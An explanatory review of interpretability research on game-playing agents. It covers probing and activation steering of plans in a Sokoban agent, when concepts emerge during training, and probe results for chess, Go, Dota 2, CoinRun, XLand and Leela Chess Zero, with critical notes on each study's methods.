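In Sokoban, a player walks around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The network design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in simulator of the game for trying out moves. The network is a stack of recurrent layers, and each layer holds a set of activations for every square of the grid. A layer updates each square mainly by combining information from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The whole stack runs several times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Activations carry over between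 ticks and between moves, so the network can continue a computation from earlier.

Bush and colleagues' agent has three layers and runs for three ticks per move. They probed the part of each layer's memory called the cell state, which has 32 activations per square. After they trained the agent on 250 million moves, it solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planning agent should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler recurrent network.

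The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the network must be doing something useful with the extra ticks, but it need not be planning. A recurrent network starts a level with nothing in its memory, and extra ticks could help any calculation that takes time to settle, even one that doesn't involve future moves.

A similar agent seems to gain time to plan by walking in circles. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Forcing it to stand still for six steps first eliminated about 75% of these early circles.

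### A direction for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores its plan as a map, with a direction on each square it intends to use. They defined two concepts for every square:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and "never", which means that the event won't happen again in that level. The board doesn't show these values, so the researchers let the agent finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions by what the agent did afterwards.

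The smallest probes use only the 32 activations for the square in question and have 160 weights. A larger version also uses the activations for the eight surrounding squares. For comparison, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values.

| Probe input | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3×3 squares | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3×3 squares |
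|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because its probe receives only the contents of that square on the raw board, such as a wall, a box or a target, which are almost no help in predicting where a box will go. The gap still shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the relevant square. An untrained network would be a stricter baseline.

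Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on hard levels, and it correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a layer's activations for the whole board as input and had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but their predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of probes trained on the raw board. If the researchers had tested only this concept, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

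### A route that the agent gives up

An agent can predict its own moves without planning, since habitual moves are also predictable. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for evaluation, they decoded the box directions for the whole board after every tick and tracked how those directions changed.

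In one level, the map after the first tick shows the upper-left box going down into a corridor and then right along it to the central target. This is the shortest route for that box, but it can't work because the box would block the corridor. The agent couldn't get to the box's left side to push it right, and it couldn't reach another box and target in the lower left. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces the arrows along the corridor. All this happens within the agent's first two steps.

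The researchers built this level to make the change easy to see and chose which example to show. A change in the arrows also doesn't show what caused it, so they changed the board in the middle of a level. When they added a wall across a planned route, the decoded plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

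A test with corridors of different lengths gives firmer evidence because it yields numbers. Each corridor has a box right next to a target at its mouth, and another box and target at its far end. If the agent pushes the near box onto its target first, it blocks the corridor and fails the level. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any extra thinking steps, but needed three extra steps to reach that rate with 14-square corridors. We would expect this if the plan spread back from the far end a few squares at a time. In the longest corridors, the decoded maps show the plan spreading this way, and the agent's first move changes once the path reaches the entrance.

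### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these maps, Bush and colleagues edited them. A one-square probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each value $k$ of the concept. Adding this list to the activations $g$ at square $(x, y)$,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

raises the probe's score for that value at that square.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors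 of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their success varied widely from one vector to the next, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in every layer on the walking levels. Almost any large change along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The researchers also tried adding only the direction vectors, without changing anything along the short route. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box routes. The most convincing result is therefore for box routes in layer 3, where the probe's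 vectors worked 20 times as often as random ones.

Another experiment improved the agent's play. In 200 levels where an easy push blocks a corridor, the agent failed every time unless it had extra computation time. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve many of them without the extra time. Simply damaging the network would be unlikely to improve its play.

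A probe may score best at one layer while edits work best at another. Bush and colleagues also trained a network with nine layers and one tick per move. Box routes were slightly easier to decode from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to layer 6 changed the agent's behaviour much more often. They suggest that layer 6 determines the route and the later layers hold a copy of it.

### Does steering work on ordinary levels?

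Taufeeque and colleagues object that handcrafted levels with two clear routes are an easy test. They edited their own agent's activations at about 24,000 moments in standard hard levels and measured how often its next action changed as intended. Instead of always adding the same vector, they made the smallest change that would bring the probe's score up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p^{\top}h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

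where $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

Edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time and edits to agent directions only 7.1%. Some of the failures were sensible, because the agent often avoided pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

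This reverses the earlier result, in which the agent's path was easier to change than a box's route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same network, gives a likely reason. The agent's plan for its own movements affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and the tests on hard levels included many moments when it was. In Bush and colleagues' walking levels, the agent chose its path before reaching any box. Both results can be right, but the high success rates for agent paths don't carry over to ordinary play.

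The tests also differed in how much of the plan they changed. The edits on hard levels changed only the current square of the box or agent, so the rest of the board still held the old plan. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route as "never" and kept doing so until the level ended.

### When the plans appeared in training

Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million moves and saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they trained new one-square probes and measured their macro F1. They also gave the agent 1,000 medium-difficulty levels with and without five steps of standing still, and counted how many more it solved with those steps.

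The extra time helped little at checkpoints with low probe scores and helped more as the scores rose, for both concepts and in all three layers. Early in training, the agent also began to improve its decoded plan while standing still, at the checkpoints where the extra time began to help it solve more levels.

Bush and colleagues write that the agent benefits reliably from extra time only once its plan representations are sufficiently formed. The evidence shows only that the representations and the benefit developed in the same period, not that one is a precondition for the other. The main plot shows probe score against extra levels, so it doesn't show which began to rise first. As in chess and Hex, general improvement could also have driven both.

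The count of extra levels may also be biased. The paper's appendix describes it as the number of levels that the agent fails by default but solves after standing still. This count doesn't subtract levels that the agent solves by default but fails after standing still, so an agent whose play merely changed at random would appear to benefit.

### Labels that change with the agent

The Sokoban concepts describe what the agent itself will do, so their labels can change between checkpoints, whereas the chess concepts give a position the same label at every checkpoint. A Sokoban label is a function $c(x, s, \theta)$ of the board $x$, the square $s$ and the agent's current parameters $\theta$, and it also depends on what the agent has already seen in the level. Bush and colleagues therefore trained and tested each checkpoint's probes on levels played by that checkpoint.

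This keeps the labels correct but makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose an early checkpoint pushes a box into a corner and then wanders until time runs out. The correct label for every square on the box's proper route is then "never". Even if the network had encoded that route, a probe that found it would score worse. As the agent improves, its behaviour may become easier to predict, and directions may replace "never" on more squares. Either change could raise or lower macro F1 even if the network represents its intentions equally well throughout.

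The definition also affects what the probes can reveal about lead time. Because the labels record the moves the agent makes, including bad ones, a plan that would solve a level can count as a correct prediction only if the agent carries it out. The probes therefore can't detect knowledge of a solution in an agent that never acts on it.

One remedy would be to probe every checkpoint on the same boards with the same labels, such as the routes that the fully trained agent takes. This would show when the network began to encode good solutions, but not when it began to encode its own plans. Researchers could also repeat the raw-board baseline at each checkpoint. If the baseline rose too, the agent's behaviour would simply have become more predictable.

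The close link between plans and extra time may not last through training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra time appeared within the first 70 million moves. After that, the benefit grew slightly and then plateaued on hard levels, but slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect that the agent learned when it needed to think on medium levels and so needed the extra time less. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, probe scores were still somewhat lower at 50 million moves than at the end of training. If that agent followed the same course, its plans kept improving while its benefit from extra time on medium levels declined, so the benefit would be a useful sign that planning had begun but a poor measure of how good the planning had become.

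### How the network builds a route

The 2025 analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues used no probes. Their network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 track the paths of boxes or of the agent. A typical one is active on the squares where the agent will push a box to the right.

They tested this by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while still letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The network evidently depends on the path channels to remember its plan from one step to the next.

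The connections between the channels show how the plan grows. At the start, the network marks a few squares beside boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each mark about one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two pieces meet. Bush and colleagues had inferred this two-way search by watching the decoded maps. The weights tend to extend a path straight ahead and turn it when it can't continue straight.

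Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along a path and erase it, so that another path can replace it. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

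These findings bear on whether the agent evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't compare several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because they could find no representation of such values. The later analysis found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but the activations don't measure how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that one connects first, and the researchers used this weakness to make it choose a longer one. The agent does reject routes that run into obstacles, which is a limited kind of evaluation. Rejecting those routes isn't enough in the corridor example, where the problem was that the agent couldn't get to the right side of the box.

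### What the probes missed

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a predictive rather than causal representation, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely accompany the plan. Their evidence is strong for the agent's movements, where directly editing the channels changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for editing with the probe. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference little larger than the margins of error. The box probe therefore captured most of what mattered, even if it also gave weight to some irrelevant channels.

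The analysis also found that when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, some of the path channels store the second push well before the first has happened. The information moves to other channels when the second push is next. The probes could not have shown this early storage, because the box concept allows only one label per square, for the next push.

The channel analysis covers one trained network in detail. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks of the same design that they trained separately, so the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

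*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI research agents repeated part of the original investigation. Groups of these agents studied whether a trained Sokoban agent forms internal plans, without access to the paper by Bush and colleagues or the internet. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. They usually found similar concepts, but had more trouble using them to steer the Sokoban agent and missed the two-way search. Other AI systems given the same task recovered less than a fifth of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe at the start. The result is some evidence that other investigators would find the same concepts, although Chung also co-authored the original study. Recovering the findings from a trained agent also doesn't show that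 they would hold for a new one.

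## Do the findings hold in other games and other kinds of agent?

The chess, Hex, Capture the Flag and Sokoban agents all started from random parameters and practised on many varied situations. Other researchers have probed agents that differ in the game they play, the data they learned from, the design of the network or the variety of their training. Most of these studies cover only finished agents, so they show what can be decoded but not when it became decodable. The exceptions are studies of small-board chess, the video game Dota 2, a grid world, and language models trained to play a board game.

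### Chess on a smaller board

Few research groups have the computing power to retrain AlphaZero, which played an estimated 44 million games against itself. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) reduced the computation needed by shrinking the board. One agent learned on a 4-by-5 board from 25,000 games, and another, with a larger network, learned on a 6-by-6 board from 200,000. Both used self-play and tree search.

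At successive checkpoints, they probed for four yes/no concepts: having more pieces than the opponent, being able to capture the opponent's queen, being in check, and having a checkmate available. They used the same kind of probe as the AlphaZero study and the same rescaled measure of accuracy. No archive of human games exists for these boards, so they took positions from games between checkpoints, with some randomness added to the moves. Probes trained on random labels scored about zero.

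On the smaller board, material advantage became decodable first. The threat to the queen followed after about 30 rounds of training, each of 250 games, and checkmate after about 50. All the scores levelled off by about round 100. Hammersborg and Strümke's explanation is that early in training the agent moves almost at random, so it can only checkmate by accident, and it does so more often when it has more pieces. AlphaZero's value output also responded to material first, so this pattern doesn't seem to depend on one board or one network.

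The results on the larger board don't confirm this order, because probes could already detect material advantage and checkmate in the network before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry the input forward. The early rise on the smaller board may therefore show when a small network made the piece count easy for probes to read, as with the difference in piece count in AlphaZero.

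The 4-by-5 agent also plays almost perfectly. It draws nearly all its games, and a complete search shows that best play leads to a draw. But probes detected check only weakly at every checkpoint. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to matter because it rules out most moves, and they suspect that the proportion of legal moves on such a small board explains the result. Another possibility is that the agent's search already excludes illegal moves, so detecting check would help the network little. On the 6-by-6 board, the score for check rose throughout training, mainly in the last layers. In Hex, probes also detected short-term concepts best near the outputs.

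### Predicting events in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight for about 40 minutes to destroy each other's towers and finally the opposing base. OpenAI Five plays it with five recurrent networks, one for each character on its team. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system trained for 180 days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

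Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tested whether the networks' memory contains information about events still to come. For versions of the agent saved during training, they fitted decoders, which were small non-linear networks, to the recurrent activations. For an event such as the fall of a tower, the decoder had to predict

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

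where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is $1 - 1/900$. The target is 1 just before the event and shrinks with every frame of distance from it. With about 7.5 frames a second, a tower that will fall in a minute gives a target of about 0.6. The training data came in slices of 34 seconds, too short to include many of the events, so the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice stood in for the rest of the game.

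On 1,000 self-play games, the decoders' predictions of the team's own objectives stopped improving by version 10,000, while their predictions of the opponents' objectives kept improving until version 56,000, the last. Decoders for later versions also made their first correct predictions earlier in the game, and Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Similarly, in Capture the Flag, knowledge about the agent's own base came before knowledge about the opponents' base.

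Raiman and colleagues don't report results for a decoder trained on the raw game state, and without that comparison the evidence for planning is weak. As in Capture the Flag, a decoder, especially a non-linear one, may be able to predict what happens next from the characters' positions alone. The labels also depend on what the agents do later, as in Sokoban. Predictions of the team's own objectives may have stopped improving because the opponents had got better and were harder to attack successfully. In a game against the world champions, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower and dropped the prediction when an opposing character came to defend it. This could mean that the agent changed its plan, or only that the decoder updated its forecast.

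Another measurement by Raiman and colleagues avoids both problems because it needs no decoder and no recorded games. The network stores a list of numbers for each action, and they compared the lists for pairs of actions with similar uses. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was near zero at the start, had clearly risen by version 5,000 and levelled off around version 30,000. This is cleaner evidence that knowledge built up gradually, though only about pairs that people already knew to be similar.

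### Networks that learn from other players

An agent that learns by copying others may pick up different concepts from one that learns by trying to win. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compares two fully trained Go networks. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached a good amateur's rating. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo Zero did, and is much stronger.

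Many Go terms are too vague to define in code, so Tomlin and colleagues took their labels from human commentary. They collected 9,524 full-size games on which volunteers had written 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, a linear probe predicted from the activations whether the comment on a position used the term. The table gives the AUROC for five of these terms.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
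|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | repeated captures at one point | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | demand an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Words that were easy to predict from one network were also easy to predict from the other, with a correlation of 0.97 between the scores. This may be because imitation and reinforcement learning lead to much the same concepts, or because both sets of probes used the same noisy labels. "Up" and "force" have everyday meanings and would be hard to predict from any network, while "fuseki" (the opening) might be predictable just from the number of stones. Even "opponents", one of 60 control words that are not Go terms, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Training did help in the imitation network, since the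 Go terms were easier to predict from it than from an untrained network of the same design. To find out whether the two trained networks agree because of what they learned, one would need to know how well the untrained network's ranking of the words matches theirs.

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98, and scored best in the early layers. Probes for terms from the commentary scored best in the middle and late layers, which Tomlin and colleagues take as a sign that those layers encode abstractions like the ones people write about. Another possible explanation is that commentators tend to discuss which move is good, which is what the late layers compute. Of the four patterns, ladders were the hardest to decode, and they were easier to decode from the stronger network. The imitation agent often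 misplayed ladders, which is consistent with the probe results, though this comparison is informal.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) followed a network through training as it learned to imitate expert agents. The experts walked across a 7-by-7 grid and visited coloured squares in a set order. The network, a transformer like those used in language models, learned to predict the experts' next moves without being told the order. The concept they studied was the expert's current subgoal, one of four pairs of colours.

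They probed all six layers, and the input to the first, at five points between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps, and averaged the results over ten models. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle. The model has to infer the subgoal from the expert's moves, so no probe could be right all the time. In the last layer, accuracy was lower for models trained beyond 100,000 steps than for models trained for fewer steps.

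Someone who probed only that layer might conclude that the model was losing track of the subgoals, but an intervention suggests otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix $U$ for each subgoal, which changes the activations $e$ in one layer while the model stays frozen:

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

Switching on these matrices one after another in the middle of the network made the model complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had never seen. This worked better the longer the model had trained, even though the last-layer probe score fell. Some of the skill may come from the matrices, since they were fitted to expert moves, but the same fitting procedure gave better results on later models.

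An agent can also begin with knowledge from earlier training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes three language models that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. In one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and which moves were legal all scored perfectly before this training. The model can read the first two from the prompt, so probing for them reveals as little about learning as probing for piece counts does in chess. A harder test measured whether the model's activations were more alike for boards that are mirror images or rotations of each other than for unrelated boards. The AUROC was 0.70, partly because mirrored and rotated boards have the same piece counts, and it did not rise during training. For agents like these, a record of when concepts appeared would have to start with the original language training.

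### A chess network with no policy output

Stockfish, whose older formula supplied many of the concepts in the AlphaZero study, now evaluates positions with a small neural network. The network has a value output but no policy output, and a conventional search uses its evaluations. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the finished network on 100,000 positions generated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. They fitted linear probes to the input and to the activations after the first hidden layer.

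All the concepts were easier to decode after that layer than from the input. The score more than quadrupled for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, but hardly changed for "space". Pálsson and Björnsson then used Shapley values to estimate how much each concept contributes to the network's evaluation. A Shapley value averages the improvement from adding a concept over all combinations of the other concepts. Material contributed the most (0.412), followed by "winnable" (0.187), while "space" contributed only 0.002.

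A concept therefore seems to become easier to read from the network when the network's evaluation depends on it. But "winnable" and "space" are the clearest examples. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a doctoral thesis on explaining game-playing agents, Pálsson (2024) reports that concepts' probe results are only moderately correlated with their importance. A concept's probe score is thus a poor substitute for measuring its influence.

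King safety shows why. Probes matched Stockfish's king-safety formula poorly, and king safety contributed 0.019 to the network's evaluation, compared with 0.086 to the old formula's. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides and found that the old formula often exaggerated the danger to a king, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. The network apparently assesses king safety differently from Stockfish's formula, so the low probe score reflects how the concept was defined.

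Stockfish's network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without search. AlphaZero's network has similar abilities, but they could have come from learning either to choose moves or to evaluate positions. Stockfish's network has no policy output, so learning to choose moves can't be necessary for this kind of foresight.

### Do chess concepts transfer to Chess960?

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides. The rules hardly change, but memorised openings become useless. Concepts such as control of the centre still apply, so testing a probe on Chess960 can show whether it depends on familiar arrangements of pieces.

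In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a fully trained transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They took standard positions from a suite of 1,500 that experts had sorted by strategic theme. Strong players chose and labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The table shows the accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe, a linear probe with a sparsity penalty, trained only on standard positions.

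| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues' figures show that linear probes could still detect in Chess960 most of what they could detect in standard chess. Across all three kinds of probe, the largest drop is under 12 percentage points and the smallest under two. The researchers describe the loss as 10–20%, which is larger than their figures show, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns.

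The losses may also come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions can pick up cues that only work in standard chess, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both games. Training new probes on Chess960 should solve this, but those probes often did even worse. They had only 240 training positions for 1,024 input activations, so poor results were likely regardless of what the network represented. A larger set of Chess960 positions, with probes trained on the raw board for comparison, would show whether the losses come from the network or the probes.

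In the same study, accuracy fell from 70–85% in layers 2–5 to 50–65% in layer 15, but in AlphaZero, scores for many concepts rose through the early blocks and then stayed level. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. But their linear probes read only the activations at the place in the input where the network scores a move, and by layer 15 those may hold little except the score. A probe that read the activations for the whole input also became less accurate with depth, but it was the weakest of the three from the start.

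Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network on Stockfish's choice of move in about 500 million positions and then tested its play. In Chess960 starting positions, 96.45% of its moves were legal, although nothing in the set-up prevented illegal ones. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, compared with 56.3% in ordinary test positions. But many opening moves are about equally good, and its move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% in ordinary positions. Like the probe scores, its play got worse but did not collapse. The play results and the probe scores can't be matched concept by concept, because the play was tested in starting positions and the probes in positions chosen to illustrate a strategic theme.

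Mészáros and colleagues also followed the network's behaviour during training and found that it first learned to move only its own pieces. They did not probe its activations, so it is unknown whether a probe could have detected piece ownership earlier.

### The variety of training

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, proposed that a network develops interpretable features only if its training is varied enough. They studied CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose how many different levels an agent trained on.

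They grouped activations that tend to occur together into eight features per network, instead of training probes, and showed which parts of the screen made each feature raise or lower the value output. Two researchers then judged whether each feature consistently corresponded to one kind of object that mattered to the game. The table averages the results over both judges and over two agents for each number of levels.

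| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. An agent trained on only 100 levels can do this by memorising them, and its value output seemed to track the time left in a level based on irrelevant background objects. With thousands of levels, recognising saws and enemies works better than memorising.

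The trend is strong, but the individual figures are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. The rows compare separate, fully trained agents, so they don't show when features appear during training.

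Hilton and colleagues showed that at least some of the features matter to the agent's play by editing the weights of a fully trained agent to blind it to saws. The edited agent lost 12.76% of levels to saws, up from 0.37% before the edit, while losses to enemies barely changed. When the researchers made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect saws besides the removed feature.

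If the hypothesis is right, probing worked in chess, Capture the Flag and Sokoban partly because the agents had varied training. None of those studies included an agent with a narrow range of experience. But a linear probe might still detect whether a saw is ahead, even in a network whose features look meaningless to people. Nobody has tested this by training probes on the agents in the table.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, and probed each agent's network for the landmarks that the others would end up covering. At first the probes did suspiciously well. The agents had always trained with the same partners and had settled into habits. One took landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its goal by giving the same answer every time. The habits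 also made the agents inflexible. When this agent played with two scripted partners, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes if the partners left landmark 3 free, but in only 5% if they left landmark 1 free.

Matiisen and colleagues then shuffled the agents' roles in every training episode. The new agents did as well with scripted partners as with each other. Probes on their first hidden layer predicted the other agents' landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and did better than probes on the raw observations. Accuracy was above chance from the first moment of an episode, before anyone's movements could have revealed a goal. The network may therefore just compute who is closest to which landmark, which is useful for cooperation but simpler than inferring intentions. The researchers probed finished agents and tracked accuracy over an episode, not over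 training.

The most varied training was in XLand, a simulated world in which DeepMind generated a vast number of landscapes and goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) analysed the trained agent with a map, a flat grid of reference points, instead of probes. They fitted the grid to unlabelled activations from 30,000 episodes and assigned each moment to its nearest point. They counted a property as represented if the points alone could predict it with at least 80% accuracy, averaged between cases where it was true and cases where it was false.

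By this standard, the agent represented whether it was holding an object and whether it was currently earning reward. The second is notable because the agent never receives the reward as an input and has to work it out from its view and its goal. However, the network has a separate output for predicting which parts of the goal are fulfilled, which may have encouraged the agent to keep track. When a goal could be met in several ways, the map showed no sign that the agent represented the state of the alternatives it wasn't pursuing. This negative result is weak because the map groups moments by overall similarity, so it can miss a property that affects only a few activations, which a linear probe might find easily.

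Stooke and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of this agent, but only in how they behaved. In a game where two players could either cooperate or try to dominate, later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated very early versions more often. To do this, the agent would have needed some way to tell a capable partner from a weak one. Probing the checkpoints for the partner's ability could have shown whether that knowledge came before the change in behaviour.

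## Can a network contain the right answer and still play the wrong move?

Even after training, a network can represent the right answer internally and still play the wrong move. The best-studied example is the chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. It normally uses tree search, but its policy output is strong enough to study alone. A bot that played from the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network, without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

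### Future moves inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network looks ahead internally, as the Sokoban agent seems to. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate list of 768 activations for each square of the board. Its attention heads carry information between squares, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much one square receives from the other. A move's final score depends only on the activations of the squares where it starts and ends, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on those moves' squares.

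They used Lichess puzzles, each of which has one winning first move and a known best line. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing ones that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one.

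The first test was an intervention called activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose a change that ruined the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the smaller network, so it would matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

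Replacing the activations of the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, averaged only 0.55. Leela's choice of first move therefore depends heavily on what it stores at the square where a piece will land two moves later.

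In the second test, the researchers removed a single link. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the weight for that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads have weights that match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

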